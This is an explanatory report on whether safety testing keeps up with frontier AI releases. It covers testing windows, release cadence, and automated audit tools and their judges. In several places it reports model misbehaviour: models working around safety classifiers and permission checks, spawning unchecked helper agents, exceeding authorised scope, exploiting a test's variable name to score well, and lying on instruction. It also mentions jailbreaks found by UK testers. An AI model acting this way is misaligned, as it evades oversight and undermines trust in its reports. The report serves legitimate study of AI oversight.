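# Whether safety testing and legal review can keep up with the pace of frontier AI releases

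## How a frontier model gets from training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Only a few companies make them, including OpenAI (the GPT series) and Anthropic (the Claude series). Before a new model goes on sale, company staff and some outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, engineers build protections against misuse, and executives decide whether to release it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each went through some version of this process every few weeks or months.

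### Training and the versions along the way

Training has two parts. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the sources as public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models wrote. (A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, covering its tests, their results and the release decision. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.) In post-training, researchers turn the raw model into an assistant that behaves roughly as they want.

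During training, engineers save copies of the model, known as checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). The checkpoint a company intends to release is the release candidate.

Testing starts on early checkpoints. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, testers evaluated several checkpoints with ordinary safety training and several "helpful-only" ones without it. They use helpful-only versions because they can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses to discuss them. Some checkpoints did better on weapons questions, others on hacking or autonomous work, and Anthropic included every checkpoint's scores in its final assessment.

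This also gives testers more time, because a slow test can begin before the final version exists. Those who tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help with biological weapons generally used an earlier helpful-only checkpoint, which Anthropic considered representative. According to one line of the card, all of these evaluations used the final version, but the detailed account a few pages later contradicts it. Using an earlier checkpoint seems reasonable for testing knowledge of virology, but it is less reliable for testing behaviour, which late post-training can still change.

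Developers can have little time to work on a finished model before releasing it. Fable 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and came out on 1 September, which left at most 63 to 92 days, depending on the exact cutoff date, for all work on the finished version. The public web data for Opus 4.6 ended in May 2025, and the model launched more than eight months later, in February 2026. Training can continue after the data cutoff, so these intervals are only upper limits on testing time.

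During internal deployment, the company's own staff and systems use the model, usually before the public can. This work produces software and research, as well as evidence of how the model behaves. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launching helper agents with their permission checks switched off. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 runs, a laboratory test of 1,000 independent runs has about a 90% chance of missing it, so some faults only turn up after a lot of use.

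### The kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks are automated evaluations, which software or another model runs and scores with little human work per case. On one set of virology questions with images, human experts averaged 0.221 and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Automated scores are not always useful, though. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can design DNA that gets past DNA suppliers' screening, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work in a living cell.

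Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. In Anthropic's version for weapons risks, specialists develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0, so the results of panels this small depend on which experts take part.

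An uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do a dangerous task, compared with people who lack it. These trials are slow because testers have to recruit participants, wait while they work and grade what they produce. In a related exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease, and independent experts graded the plans. Every team had the model, so there was no comparison group, but seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

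An alignment assessment covers whether the model behaves as its makers intend, such as whether it lies, cheats or oversteps its permissions. Much of Anthropic's assessment relies on an automated behavioural audit, in which one model probes another through many simulated conversations or tasks and a judge model scores the results. OpenAI wrote a new alignment test for GPT-6 Astra only after an unpredictable incident, an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face through OpenAI's own models. The testers set a hard or impossible task and watch whether the model goes beyond its authorised limits. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

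In a third-party evaluation, people outside the company test the model. They include METR, a research organisation that measures what models can do on their own, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Anthropic runs most of its tests in-house, but outside testers also find weaknesses. An external bug bounty on Claude Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak (a general method of getting past the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing, but Anthropic reported at the launch that the UK AISI had made progress towards one "within a brief initial testing window". The testing window is the time between a tester's first access to a model and the decision to release it. Much of the dispute over pace is about how short this window can get.

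### Thresholds, safeguards and the decision

A company judges a model's test scores against its safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities are dangerous and what the company must do when a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as over the lower threshold as a precaution and judged it to be under the higher one. OpenAI has a comparable scale, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that Astra was OpenAI's first model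 with "critical" cybersecurity capability.

It has become harder to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. For Opus 4.6, one threshold was the ability to completely replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The model had already passed most of the benchmark scores that were meant to rule this out, so Anthropic relied on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it. The company wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". Such a survey can be quick, but it is much weaker evidence than a test that the model fails.

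Safeguards come next. For Fable 5, Anthropic's engineers built classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release "both safely and quickly", and that they would catch some harmless requests. This made the model less useful but allowed a faster release, because a broad filter takes less time to get right than a precise one and can be narrowed after launch. Most of the tests can't be sped up by accepting a less useful model.

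Companies base the release decision on documents. For Opus 4.6, specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate team criticised the report, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided which level of protection the model needed. A company can also withhold a model from general release or delay it. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because its capabilities had increased so much, and gave only a limited group of partners access for defensive security work. OpenAI released Astra to selected customers before making it available to everyone else.

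The company publishes the system card on launch day. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 came out with the model on 9 June, and the company corrected it two days later, mostly to fix small errors such as figures that named the wrong model. The separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 came out five days after that model's launch. Practice differs a lot between companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the adoption of such documents as uneven and finds that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically.

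Work on the model continues after launch. Anthropic's safety staff monitor use, and the company keeps traffic from its strongest models for 30 days so that they can look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. They adjust the classifiers based on what they find. A company can also withdraw a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Monitoring can't replace testing for harms that a single successful attempt could cause.

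### How fast the releases come

The OpenAI dates below come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks software product lifetimes, and are for the first model with each version number. The Anthropic dates come from the company's *Release notes* and, for the last row, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Series | Model | Released | Days since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
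| OpenAI GPT | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| | GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September 2026 | 26 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | 49 |
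| Claude Opus | Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| | Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
| | Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| | Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| | Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Fable | Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | – |
| | Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 84 |
| | Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 69 |

Some of these dates depend on which customers are counted. OpenAI's *Changelog* has GPT-5.5 reaching outside developers one day later than the table does, and GPT-5.3-Codex 19 days later. GPT-6.1 Sol is also a cheaper model than Astra, and 75 days passed between one Astra and the next.

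The gaps between OpenAI's releases average 52 days. The first four average 52.5 days and the last five 51.4, so the pace is high but, by this measure, not accelerating.

Anthropic's rows understate the testing and review workload because its series overlap. Including Sonnet and Haiku, the company released eleven models between 29 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, or about one every 34 days. Five of them came in the 96 days from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 was then released before Fable 5.2. If the same specialists review every model, the 34-day interval matters more to them than the 84-day or 69-day intervals.

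### New models and updates

Not every release needs the full set of tests. Among the smaller ones are OpenAI's updates to "chat-latest", a label that always points to a current ChatGPT model. OpenAI changed the model behind it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records another small update on 29 October, when OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for some ChatGPT users. People would not expect an update like that to require a new bioweapons trial. Under Anthropic's rules, the company may skip high-effort work such as uplift trials for a model that does not push the frontier, on the grounds that the results are unlikely to change the risk assessment.

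The version number is a poor guide to whether an update is minor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports large gains over Fable 5.1, from 32.4% to 49.1% on a difficult coding benchmark and from 27.6% to 64.9% in simulated robotics. Behaviour can also get worse while capability improves. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to lie when a customer's instructions told it to, and it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A company has to test an update to find out whether it is minor, so the exemption for minor updates can cover the expensive tests but hardly the cheap ones.

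Whether testing and legal review keep up can therefore be measured by comparing the days available with the days needed. The time available runs from the day the release candidate exists to the planned launch date. The time needed is the longest chain of checks that must be done in sequence on that version, including the time people need to read the results, fix problems and test again. Tests that run in parallel add only as much time as the slowest of them, and tests on an earlier checkpoint add none if that checkpoint was representative of the release candidate. For example, if the slowest test takes 20 days, the repairs 10 and the retest 5, the company needs 35 days. If it leaves only 15, it has to skip some of this work or launch before the results are in.

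Staffing is a second limit. With a new model every 34 days, a check that occupies its only team for 50 days falls further behind with each release, even if every launch waits for it. Judging whether a necessary check can keep up therefore requires knowing both how many days it takes and how many days are available for it.

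## How much time testers get before a release

AI companies rarely publish how long their own staff spend testing a model. Most of the public evidence comes from leaks and from outside testers, who sometimes report when they got a model and when they had to stop. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing periods that companies and testers had disclosed for models up to GPT-5.5. An AI model did most of the compiling, and miclchen checked only some entries, but the list quotes the original documents.

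### From six months to "just days"

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. The testing lasted six months, according to press reports. A person familiar with the testing said that dangerous capabilities were discovered two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, so a one-week test might have missed them. But GPT-4 was the first model for which OpenAI supported independent outside evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers presumably spent some of the six months working out how to test such a model, and later testers could build on that work.

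The next well-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* said that safety testing took a single week, and that members of the safety team were pressured to rush a new set of catastrophic-risk tests so that management could keep its launch date. OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." A representative of the team responsible for the tests said it had done them, but in a compressed period.

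According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, however, outside red teamers had access to various versions of the model from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. Both accounts can be true, because the red teamers and the catastrophic-risk team were doing different work, partly on different versions. A single figure for "testing time" can therefore make testing seem longer or shorter than it was.

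In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they now had "just days" to evaluate new models, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). They attributed the change to competition. A person familiar with the testing of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, told the Financial Times, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important."

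The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarised two more specific complaints from the report. OpenAI had committed to tests in which specialists fine-tune a model (train it further on custom data) to find out how dangerous someone determined to misuse it could make it. The company had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to OpenAI's practice of testing checkpoints and then changing the model further.

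OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

Not every tester had "just days". METR tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini for three weeks. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, which matches if it counted working days. The complaint about fine-tuning is stronger because outsiders could check it. The safety report for o3-mini included a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model.

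In July 2026, shortly before Heidecke left, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote in a memo that the demands on safety kept increasing and that "release cycles have come down greatly". aidatumpoint quoted the memo in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*.

### What outside testers got

The table shows how long some outside testers had with a model before its launch. Besides METR and UK AISI, they include the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models; and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The entries up to GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's list, and those for Mythos 5.1 come from Anthropic's system card and press reports.

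| Model | Launch | Tester | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | METR | 12 days |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access, 3 of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Less than a week each |
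| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| | | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| | | CAISI | 1 week |
| | | Apollo | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR | 10 working days |
| | | UK AISI | None |

These figures don't show a steady decline. METR had six to twelve days in September 2024, about a week in early 2025, three or four weeks in mid-2025 and about two weeks since. But UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models shrank from eight days to three working days, and then to nothing for Mythos 5.1. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, and the institute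 had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* raised the question of why Anthropic treated this model differently but did not answer it.

A common benchmark is 20 working days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most of these evaluations. METR got GPT-5 four weeks, or exactly 20 working days, before its release, though the evaluation took only three of those weeks. No later entry in the table exceeds 10 working days.

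According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, testers who have only one to three weeks can run public benchmarks, try known prompting tricks and find the obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build the software that an agent needs to show its full ability, or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons. The likely result is a false negative, where testers miss a dangerous ability that the model has.

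Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the launch, but had less time to test than those dates suggest. It expected that the necessary experiments would take a long time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one.

METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it called the work preliminary. It ran only a small number of its own tests and relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic cites METR's findings as consistent with its own judgement that the model's risk in automating AI research is low, though METR wrote that it had not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's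 policies. The findings are useful evidence from a competent outsider, but they aren't an independent check of the release decision.

The company also needs time to act on what the testers find. METR stopped testing o1-preview three days before the launch, and it gave OpenAI preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before its release. SecureBio finished testing GPT-5.5 on 9 April, two weeks before the release, which is a longer margin than most. The dates when executives made their decisions are not public, so the real margins were probably shorter.

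Many testing windows are undisclosed, and miclchen left every model without a published duration out of the table. Google's early 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 Pro mentions only "a number of weeks". OpenAI's 2025 account of its external testing sets no standard length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes SecureBio's results in detail but gives no dates for its work. Testers can't always publish the missing durations themselves, because OpenAI requires them to sign non-disclosure agreements and submit publications for its approval. The missing windows could be longer or shorter than the published ones, so the table isn't a fair sample of the industry.

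### Which tests more computing power can shorten

A short window matters less if the tests are quick. Benchmarks are the easiest to speed up because their questions are independent of one another. If a model needs a minute for each of 5,000 questions, one copy takes about 83 hours and a hundred copies take 50 minutes. The company pays for the same amount of computing either way, but it needs enough free machines to run the hundred copies at once.

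Long agent tasks are harder to shorten, because each step depends on the result of the one before. OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a widely used web browser without their help. It had up to 64 helper agents and still needed 29 hours. The experts then found that the test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, so they had the model adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The second run could not start until people had found the fault in the first, even if OpenAI had run a hundred such attempts in parallel or used faster chips to shorten each step.

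Expert red teaming can reveal a weakness quickly. In April 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's safeguards with six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Showing that no such jailbreak remains takes far longer, because six hours without finding one would prove very little. Charnock and colleagues assume a fixed number of staff when they compare short and long windows, but a company can hire more red teamers and divide the hours among them, so some of the shortage of time is really a shortage of staff. However, few people know enough about both viruses and language models to do this work, and each of them has to learn how the new model behaves.

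How long an uplift trial takes depends on how fast the participants work and, if the task involves growing cells, how fast the cells grow. Organisers can recruit early and grade quickly, but they can't shorten the task itself without changing what the trial measures. A two-day version of a six-week task would mostly show whether the model helps people get started.

The time needed to study an unexplained result is the hardest to plan. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to pick which of five candidate proteins really bind to a target, without being told how many did. When staff analysed the transcripts, they noticed that some interim versions of Astra had inferred the number from a variable name containing "single_true". OpenAI retired the test, partly for this reason. A company can run such a test overnight, but someone still has to notice that the score is misleading. Sometimes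 this happens after the launch. On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a set of health-advice benchmarks because it had configured the tests wrongly. That error had little to do with catastrophic risk, but an error in a weapons test could go unnoticed for just as long.

Developing new tests and getting outside reviews of a company's methods also take time. After Astra finished training, OpenAI built a test that measures whether a model respects warnings such as "access denied" messages. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI asked outside experts to review how it estimated the worst misuse of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, the exchange took several weeks and led OpenAI to change its procedure.

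Experience from internal use also builds up slowly. Anthropic considered its alignment evidence for Mythos 5.1 somewhat weaker than its evidence for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the newer model less by the time of the assessment. Wider internal use would produce this evidence sooner, but would also expose the company to any faults in the model.

### A six-week trial in a nine-week cycle

Suppose a company releases a model every nine weeks, which is between OpenAI's recent average of about seven weeks and the ten weeks between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. It wants to run a six-week uplift trial on each release candidate. To make things easy, suppose also that the candidate is ready on the day the previous model launches and that the participants can start immediately.

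The trial takes up the first six of the nine weeks. In week seven, experts grade the results and analysts interpret them. If the model helped the participants too much, engineers strengthen the safeguards in week eight. That leaves only week nine for retesting, the reports and the decision, with no time for delays.

The retest can't be a second uplift trial, because that would start in week nine and finish at the end of week fourteen, five weeks after the planned launch. The company has to use something quicker, such as a few days of red teaming against the new safeguards, and infer from the results that the trial participants would now have failed. For GPT-5.5, even this shorter retest was incomplete. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness UK AISI found and that its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration.

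These optimistic assumptions rarely hold. If the candidate is ready only at the end of week three, the trial ends on launch day, with no time for analysis. At Anthropic's average of 34 days between models, the trial would still be running when the next model came out.

However, testing can last longer than the interval between releases. A company with enough people to test two models at once could keep every model for fourteen weeks after its candidate was ready and still release one every nine weeks. Customers would get just as many models, each five weeks later than under the tight schedule. The obstacle is that each model would also start competing with rival models five weeks later, and the executives quoted in 2025 and 2026 were clearly worried about speed.

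The easier solution is to start testing on an earlier checkpoint, before the release candidate exists. Companies often do this, but it creates another problem.

### Testing one version and releasing another

The best-known early example is OpenAI's system card for o1, from December 2024. OpenAI ran its catastrophic-risk evaluations and external red teaming on a near-final checkpoint, then continued post-training, mainly to improve how the model followed instructions and formats, and released the later version. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied because the changes were small and the base model was the same. That was probably right for most of the results, but readers couldn't check it from the card, which did not report the same dangerous-capability tests for both versions.

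METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. UK AISI tested an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and stopped two weeks before the launch. This left more time to fix problems, but also more time for the model to change after testing.

A longer testing window makes this worse. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 working days, in which case the testers produce a thorough report on a version the company no longer plans to release. If the company freezes the model instead, it gives up a month of improvements.

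The released product can differ from the tested one even when the model has not changed. OpenAI sells GPT-5.5 Pro, a setting in which GPT-5.5 uses extra computing power in parallel. According to 4o4 AI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, OpenAI generally treated safety results for GPT-5.5 as "strong proxies" for the Pro version and tested Pro separately only where the extra computing power could make a real difference to the risks or safeguards. This saves time, but someone has to judge in advance where the difference could matter. The released safeguards can also differ from the tested ones, because engineers often adjust filters until shortly before launch.

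A mismatch between the tested and released versions matters more when the earlier checkpoint fell just short of a capability threshold, because a few weeks of post-training could then carry the model across it. They are unlikely to do so if the checkpoint fell far short. A company can check by running its quick tests on both versions. If the scores match, the slow tests would probably have given similar results. This check is less reliable for behaviour, because a new bad habit may show up only in situations that the quick tests don't cover.

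Early testing leaves time to find flaws in the tests themselves. For example, OpenAI learned about the "single_true" clue from interim checkpoints of Astra.

### Whether earlier testing makes up for short windows

Companies can reasonably answer that the last few days before a launch are only the end of a longer testing process. OpenAI gives outside testers early checkpoints, and Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Opus 4.6 during training. Red teamers started work on GPT-4o ten weeks before its launch, which became notorious for one rushed week. A team that has spent two months studying a model's earlier versions may need only a few days to confirm that the final one is similar.

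Some outside testing now works like this too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR spent a month assessing the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, without waiting for a launch. METR drew on that report in its pre-launch assessment of Mythos 5.1, so its conclusions rest on more work than the ten working days it had with the model. But the earlier work covered older models, so METR still had to use those ten days to check whether the expectations it had formed from them held for the new one.

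The argument is weakest for anything that doesn't exist until late in the process. OpenAI wrote its test of respect for warnings after training Astra, so nobody could have run it during training. Red teamers can't attack the final safeguards before engineers have finished them. An early start inside the company also doesn't help an outside institute that first gets access to the model three working days before its testing must end.

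Outside testers find things that a company's own tests can miss. In OpenAI's test for attacks on off-limits systems, Astra made none. Futurum's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reported that UK AISI found Astra acting outside its assigned scope in a minority of cases, including simulated attacks on software supply chains, even when the task stated the limits explicitly. The two tests measured different things, so the results don't contradict each other, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have been too confident in the model.

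A company could settle much of this dispute by publishing a dated log with each system card. For every test that influenced the release decision, the log would list the version tested, the start and end dates, the hours experts spent on it and what changed in the model afterwards. It would also list the tested and released versions' scores on the same quick tests, and the date the results reached the decision-makers. None of this would reveal how to build a weapon or train a model. METR has already published part of such a log for GPT-5, with dates for the first checkpoint (10 July), preliminary results (1 August) and release (7 August).

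A final testing window of a few days would be much less worrying if the logs showed that the slow tests usually began two months before launch and that the released versions scored about the same as the tested ones. If the slow tests instead began in the last two weeks, or were run on versions that later changed a lot, what people told the Financial Times about OpenAI would also be true of other developers.

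## How automated evaluation works and what it speeds up

When testers complained in 2025 that they had only days to test a model, OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. This claim is easy to believe for benchmarks, which software has always scored. More recently, models have also taken over much of the open-ended testing through automated behavioural audits.

### An automated behavioural audit, step by step

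Petri, which Anthropic open-sourced in October 2025, is a widely used tool for automated evaluation. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The company later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software, so that people outside Anthropic would see the results as neutral.

An audit starts with a "seed instruction", a short plain-English description of a situation to try. One of the built-in seeds tests whether a model flatters a user who is having a manic episode. A person usually writes the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how the company's staff brainstorm widely, try rough drafts on a few models (including older ones, which misbehave more readily), read the transcripts and rewrite any seed that led to an unconvincing scenario. Writing seeds this way is slow, but staff can do it before a new model exists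 and reuse the seeds for the next one.

The auditor model then builds a scenario from the seed. It invents a user, writes the standing instructions a business would give the model under test, and talks to that model for up to 30 turns. If the model tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up the result, so nothing happens in the real world. If the model refuses a request, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach.

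When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned attempts. It scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 scales, such as flattery or dangerous actions, and cites particular messages to explain the scores.

Finally, people read some of the transcripts, usually those with the worst scores. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells them to check first whether the audit itself worked, because a faulty audit can produce a bad score. The auditor may have set up an incoherent scene, the two models may have kept repeating themselves, or the model under test may have recognised the test.

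Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* says that a full run of more than 170 seeds, or test scenarios, typically takes "a few hours and a non-trivial API spend" (fees for using the models). The auditor usually uses most of the computing because it rereads the conversation at every turn. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, speed usually depends on how many requests the model's provider will accept at once, which should be less of a problem for a company testing its own model. If a person needed two hours to play and score each scenario, 170 scenarios would take 340 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

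The saving also makes follow-up experiments practical. In its first trial of Petri, on 14 models and 111 seeds, Anthropic noticed that some models tried to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for. The researchers then changed one detail of the scenario at a time and found that some models still tried to report a company whose "wrongdoing" was dumping clean water into the ocean.

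### From finding a behaviour to measuring it

Petri is good for finding problems but less good for measuring how common they are. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Anthropic tool, also called Bloom, for measuring this. The researcher defines one behaviour, such as sabotage. One model works out what the definition means in practice, then writes many scenarios that might prompt the behaviour. Another runs them on the model under test, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

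The team built tests for four behaviours in a few days. It ran three sets of 100 conversations for each behaviour on each of 16 models. That made 19,200 conversations, more than any team of people could have held in the same time.

The researchers tested Bloom by using hidden instructions to give models ten different quirks, then checking whether it could distinguish them from the same models without the quirks. It could for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion, and the researchers found from the transcripts that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can find a fairly obvious behaviour that someone has already described to it. Misbehaviour that is rare, or that nobody has described, is harder to detect.

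### How often the judge is wrong

Gupta and colleagues also labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. They used Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two raters rank the same items, with 1 meaning identical rankings. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75. Opus agreed with people most consistently at the two ends of the scale. But a judge that scored every transcript two points too low would still have a perfect rank correlation, and Bloom would miss every case that deserved a 7 or an 8.

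There is less published evidence on Petri's judge. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used 65 transcripts they had labelled themselves to check one of its scales, which measures whether the model remarks that it is being tested. The judge's scores matched their labels better when it scored one scale at a time than when it scored them all at once, which is Petri's faster default. At least one judge had already flagged each transcript, so the comparison could not reveal cases that every judge had missed. The researchers describe their other scores, including the one for concerning behaviour, as unvalidated.

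Cheaper models can be much worse judges. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall et al., 2026) compared several small models with GPT-5 as judges. The smallest rated 44% of the failures GPT-5 considered severe as minor or passes. Two larger ones did so about 10% of the time, and GPT-5 disagreed with its own earlier verdicts in 4% of cases. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, so they would not reveal a kind of failure that GPT-5 overlooks.

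Interpreting a judge's results requires knowing its sensitivity, the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its specificity, the share of good ones it leaves unflagged. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured both on 149 runs by AI agents. When the auditing model checked every action, it caught 81.5% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe ones, so its specificity was 88.2%. Another method, which checked only actions that looked suspicious, used 69% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and raised half as many false alarms, but it caught only 72.8% of the unsafe runs.

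The flags consist of bad transcripts the judge caught and good ones it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of transcripts, the true failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. Out of 10,000 transcripts, the judge flags 300, of which about 103 are real failures and 197 are false alarms. It misses about 26 other failures.

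When failures are rare, the estimated true rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. In this example it would be 2.5% at a specificity of 99%, and zero at 97%. Measuring specificity to within half a percentage point would take about 3,000 human-labelled good transcripts, far more than the 40 or 65 in these studies. With the 88.2% measured on agent runs, the formula gives a negative true rate, because that judge would flag 11.8% of a perfectly safe model's runs. A company that saw only 3% of runs flagged would know that the measured error rates didn't apply to its tests.

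People can read all 300 flagged transcripts and throw out the false alarms. At ten minutes each, that takes 50 hours, or less than two days for four people. Finding the misses is harder, because only about one in 380 of the unflagged transcripts is bad. It's more efficient to plant known failures, as Gupta and colleagues did with their quirks, and count how many the judge catches.

### What a clean result rules out

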